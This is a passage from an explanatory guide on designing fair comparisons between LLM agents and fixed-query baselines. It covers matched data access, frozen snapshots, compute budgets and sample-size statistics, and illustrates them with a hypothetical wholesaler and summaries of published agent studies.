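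| Design | What else it holds equal | Effect it estimates | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-book model and agent** | Nothing | Autonomy and data together | Which of the two caused the lead |
| **Closed-book model and fixed retrieval** | Lack of autonomy | Data, without autonomy | Prompt length, quality of the search |
| **Fixed retrieval and agent** | Data within reach | Autonomy, relative to that pipeline | Compute, attempts, tuning, feedback |
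| **Fixed retrieval and agent on one budget** | Data within reach, compute | Autonomy at that budget | Tuning, feedback, whether the budget suits one system better |
| **Full-information baseline and agent** | Availability of the relevant data | The gathering gap | Who selected the data, prompt length |
| **Replay and agent** | The evidence the agent read | Running as an agent, apart from choosing evidence | Turns, compute, the agent's own notes |
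| **Dummy tool and working tool** | Prompts, loop, list of tools | Data, for that agent | How the model reacts to a failed tool |
| **All four cells** | One factor at a time | Both effects and the interaction | Compute, what "an agent without data" means |

The wholesaler should also write down the scoring rules before it sees any answers, because changing them later can shift the result, as it did in the magnetism study.

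### What each system can reach

The next step is to list everything each system can reach. For the wholesaler, the list might look like this.

| | Fixed query | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales database** | Same copy | Same copy |
| **Description of tables and columns** | Yes | Yes |
| **Glossary of company terms** | Yes | Yes |
| **Worked examples** | The same ten | The same ten |
| **Scoring rules** | Yes | Yes |
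| **Error message if a query fails** | Once | Every time |
| **Results of earlier queries** | No | Yes |
| **Queries per question** | One, plus one repair | Up to 15 |

The glossary is easy to miss. If "active customer" means one who has ordered in the last 90 days, and only the agent's prompt includes that definition, some of the agent's lead comes from the definition. The last three rows differ on purpose, and the report should include them.

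*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a list of this kind. In the study, AI systems wrote test inputs to expose faulty programs in programming contests. One comparison was between a coding agent and a single call to the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nine of the table's twelve rows are the same for both, including the model, the problem statement, a correct reference program, the limit of 50 inputs and a nearly identical checklist of input types. The other three rows show that only the agent could check its inputs against the reference program while it worked, see the results of running code, and revise.

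On 19 problems with 62 faulty programs, the agent's inputs exposed 90.3% of the programs and a single call's inputs exposed 66.5% on average, a difference of 23.8 percentage points (95% interval 7.4 to 41.7). Both systems had the reference program in their prompts, so the checks gave the agent computation but no new data. Its lead could come from control over its own steps, the ability to run code, or the larger amount of computation, which the researchers say they didn't match.

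### Frozen data and full logs

The wholesaler's database changes with every order, so both systems should query a read-only copy from one date. The evaluator works out the correct answers from the same copy and states its date in every prompt, because otherwise the meaning of "this quarter" depends on when the test runs. The copy should keep the duplicate customer records and missing postcodes, because the two systems may differ in how well they handle them.

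For web tasks, an evaluator can save the pages. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran models in the same harness with either live web access or fixed snapshots. The table gives the percentage scores.

| Test | Model | Live web | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BFCL Web Search** | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| **BFCL Web Search** | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| **MultiAgentBench Research** | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3 | 33.3 |
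| **MultiAgentBench Research** | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 |

Every model did better with the snapshots than on the live web, but the gains varied widely. Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5, while GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 to 35.0. On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites blocked automated visitors, and some results were mostly advertising. UniACE warns against attributing the whole difference to the web's instability, because the snapshots also changed what the models could read. The researchers built the snapshots from each test's official reference sources and checked the contents by hand.

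If an evaluator gave one of two identical systems the live web and the other a snapshot, their scores could differ by more than 30 points. Giving both the snapshot removes that problem, although the scores may then overstate how well the systems would perform in live use.

The logs should record everything the model received, because a replay requires it. They should also record the model version, the tokens read and written, the time and the cost. Zhu and colleagues kept such records so that they could later assess other qualities, such as safety, without rerunning the agents. If the agent wins and someone asks why, the wholesaler could use its logs for a replay.

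### What still differs when the data are equal

Even when both use the same database, the agent may outperform the baseline because it gets more attempts, better feedback or a more carefully tuned prompt, or uses more computation.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues showed in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that the number of attempts matters. They re-ran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each with example tests. Their simplest new baseline called a model up to five times and stopped when a program passed the tests. A second, "warming", also raised the model's temperature with each call to make its output more varied. A third started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

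Warming was about as accurate as the best agent, with no significant difference. Of the three agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Because the agents' developers hadn't tested simple baselines, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't justify the common belief that planning, reflection and debugging made such agents accurate. They left open whether these techniques would help on harder programming tasks.

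In a similar check, Xie and colleagues built a set of 50 inputs by taking some from each of four single calls, and it exposed 79.0% of the faulty programs. This closed about half of the gap between one call and the agent without adding any autonomy. The agent still led by 11.3 points, but the interval runs from −10.2 to 33.9, so the remaining lead could be due to chance.

The wholesaler has no example tests for checking whether an answer is right, but its fixed system could write several queries independently, run them all and take the most common result.

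The evaluator can test the effect of feedback separately by running the fixed system with and without a repair step. In this step, as in the wholesaler's list above, a program passes an error message back once and asks for a corrected query. If adding the step removes most of the agent's lead, the wholesaler needs the repair step rather than the agent.

Prompt tuning is harder to equalise. If the developers spent three months on the agent's prompt and an afternoon on the baseline's, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra tuning. Both systems should get the same practice questions and the same number of revisions, and the developers shouldn't see the test questions. Tuning can affect cost as well as accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues searched automatically for settings and worked examples that would keep a question-answering system accurate with fewer tokens. With GPT-3.5, this cut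 the running cost by 53% compared with the standard automatic tuning, at similar accuracy.

Using identical prompts doesn't solve this, because a prompt can suit one system better than another. In a customer-service test for an online shop, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the test's original harness but trailed it by 28.7% to 55.7% in the shared UniACE harness. The wholesaler should therefore keep the task description, glossary and scoring rules identical, and separately tune the instructions for using each procedure.

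### Equal budgets or reported costs

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that a team of agents should be compared with the best single agent on the same total budget, counting the tokens that models read as well as those they write.

The number of tokens read matters because an agent usually rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose the wholesaler's prompt takes 2,000 tokens and each query result takes 1,000. An agent that makes ten queries calls the model eleven times, reading 2,000 tokens on the first call and 12,000 on the last, for a total of 77,000. The fixed system reads 2,000 tokens to write its query and 3,000 to answer, for a total of 5,000. For the same number of tokens read, the fixed system could answer each question 15 times and choose the most common answer.

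An equal budget can still favour one side. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a model that answers in one pass with several designs that divide the work among multiple calls. Each design had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The study concerns compute, not autonomy, because the designers fixed the order of the steps. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two tests.

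| Limit on thinking tokens | One pass | Steps in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| **1,000** | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| **10,000** | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models had almost no room to reason, and one pass did worst. Across the 96 comparisons that *PACE* (2026) averages, the sequential and debate designs were 7.7 points ahead of one pass at 100 tokens and 1.2 to 3.5 points behind at every larger limit, for an overall average of −0.7. An evaluator who tested only the 100-token limit would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested any larger limit.

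Equal limits on thinking tokens also don't guarantee equal use. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote about twice as many thinking tokens in the sequential design as in one pass. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that they capped thinking without making the models use the full allowance, and that their token counts for Gemini are approximate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, instead matched the maximum total number of steps. They compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and prompts. On financial analysis, the best kind of team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in Minecraft, the worst kind lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. With a range that wide, even a well-matched result on one task is weak evidence about another, so the wholesaler shouldn't extend its result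 from sales questions to, say, stock planning.

In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a system of cooperating agents on 53 open-ended engineering problems, such as scheduling power plants, and measured how often its solution met every physical and practical constraint. They gave all the baselines the same numerical solver, but ran each with its recommended settings and reported its time, tokens and cost. They reasoned that the designs differ so much that a single budget would unfairly penalise some of them.

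| System, all with GPT-4o | Feasible solutions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Single prompt** | 5.66% | $0.02 |
| **MM-Agent** | 7.55% | $0.81 |
| **EngiAgent, fixed order of steps** | 47.17% | $0.47 |
| **EngiAgent, model chooses the next step** | 64.15% | $0.51 |

MM-Agent's reported cost was higher than EngiAgent's and it did far worse, so spending alone can't explain EngiAgent's lead over it. Spending could still explain the lead over the single prompt, because the full system costs about as much as 25 single prompts and the researchers didn't test what 25 attempts would achieve.

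The last two rows come close to isolating autonomy. Both versions use the same specialised agents and solver at nearly the same cost, but the second lets a model decide which agent works next instead of following a fixed order. It solved 34 of the 53 problems, compared with 25 for the fixed order. With two other models, it solved 6 and 4 more problems than the fixed order, at lower cost. Chance is a less likely explanation because all three models showed a gain, though they all used the same small set of problems.

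Reporting costs is enough for a buyer, who will run each system as its developers intended, but a claim about autonomy needs more evidence if the agent both costs more and scores higher. The wholesaler can serve both purposes by running the agent at its normal settings, so that a small budget doesn't handicap it, and then letting the fixed system spend the same amount on extra queries and a vote. The wholesaler should report the fixed system's score at several levels of spending, since the score may stop rising long before the two costs are equal.

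### How many questions to ask

An answer is right or wrong, so each question scores 1 or 0, and the standard deviation is at most 0.5. If every cell has its own 200 independent questions, the standard errors are:

One cell: 0.5 / √200 = 3.5 points

Difference between two cells: √2 × 3.5 = 5.0 points

Interaction of four cells: √4 × 3.5 = 7.1 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. If the agent leads by 7 points, the interval runs from about −3 to 17, so the wholesaler couldn't tell whether the agent helps. An interaction of 5 points would have an interval from about −9 to 19. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. With 800 questions per cell, the standard error of a difference is 2.5 points, and the test would detect a true 7-point effect about 80% of the time.

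Small samples are common where each run is expensive. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks per configuration on two of their six tests. At that size, the difference between two independent cells can have a standard error of 15.8 points.

Asking the same questions in every cell is an easy way to reduce the standard errors. Some questions are hard for every system, and their difficulty cancels out in the difference when both cells include them. If the scores in each pair of cells correlate at r, the standard errors of the difference and the interaction are both multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.5, they fall to 3.5 and 5.0 points.

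Tran and Kiela report the counts needed to see this in real data. Gemini-2.5-Flash, limited to 1,000 thinking tokens, gave these results on 1,175 questions.

| | Sequence right | Sequence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **One pass right** | 265 | 124 |
| **One pass wrong** | 72 | 714 |

One pass leads by 52 questions, or 4.4 points. Only the 196 questions on which the two disagree affect the lead, and comparing them question by question gives it a standard error of 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would have given a standard error of 1.9 points. Reaching the same precision with separate sets would have taken about 2.6 times as many questions per design.

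The evaluator calculates the interaction for each question, then takes the average and its standard error. In *Fetch-then-Explore*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up a comparison that suits this analysis. They kept the model, search engine and harness the same, changed only the tools for opening and reading pages, and used the same random sample of 200 questions from one test in every condition.

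An evaluator who runs each of 200 questions three times should average the three runs for each question and still count 200 questions, not 600. Repeated runs reduce the noise from the model's varying answers, but not the noise from which questions happen to be in the test. Similarly, 20 questions that differ only in the customer's name are closer to one question than to 20. The 62 faulty programs in the study by Xie and colleagues came from only 19 problems, which helps explain why the study's intervals are so wide.

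### When equal access is impossible

Sometimes the baseline can't have what the agent has, and the wholesaler must then change the test or narrow the claim.

Privacy rules may let an agent on the company's own server read customer records but forbid sending them to an outside model. The wholesaler could run both systems on the internal model, or replace names and addresses with codes in both copies of the database. If it uses codes, it could make claims only about coded records and would have to drop questions that depend on an address.

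Cost can also prevent the evaluator from giving the baseline the same data as the agent. If the agent decides when to buy a credit report, buying one on every customer for the baseline may be too expensive. The evaluator can then remove that source from both systems and limit the claim to questions about the company's own data.

Context length is a problem mainly for full-information baselines, since 40 million order lines won't fit in a prompt. The wholesaler could use only questions whose relevant rows fit, but the result wouldn't apply to questions that need a large part of the database, where an agent that can query it may have the greatest advantage.

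If none of these changes is acceptable, the wholesaler can still compare the two systems as they are. It should report that they had different data access and shouldn't attribute any of the lead to autonomy.

### Wording the result

Suppose the wholesaler asks 200 questions. The agent gets 144 right and the fixed query 130. Both are right on 122, only the agent on 22, and only the fixed query on 8. The lead is 7 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The wholesaler then lets the fixed system spend as much as the agent, and it gets 136 right. The agent alone is right on 19 questions and this stronger baseline alone on 11. (All these numbers are invented.)

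The report could say: "On 200 questions from sales staff, with the same model and the same copy of the database, the agent answered 72% correctly and a single fixed query answered 65% correctly, a lead of 7 points for the agent (95% interval 2 to 12). When the fixed procedure had the same budget as the agent, it answered 68% correctly, and the agent's lead was 4 points (−1 to 9)." Alongside this statement, the report should list what each system could access, the costs, and the result for every question.

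The manager can't conclude from this that autonomy adds 7 points, because the lead over a baseline with equal spending is smaller and may be zero. The interval also includes a gain of 9 points, so the manager can't conclude that autonomy adds nothing.
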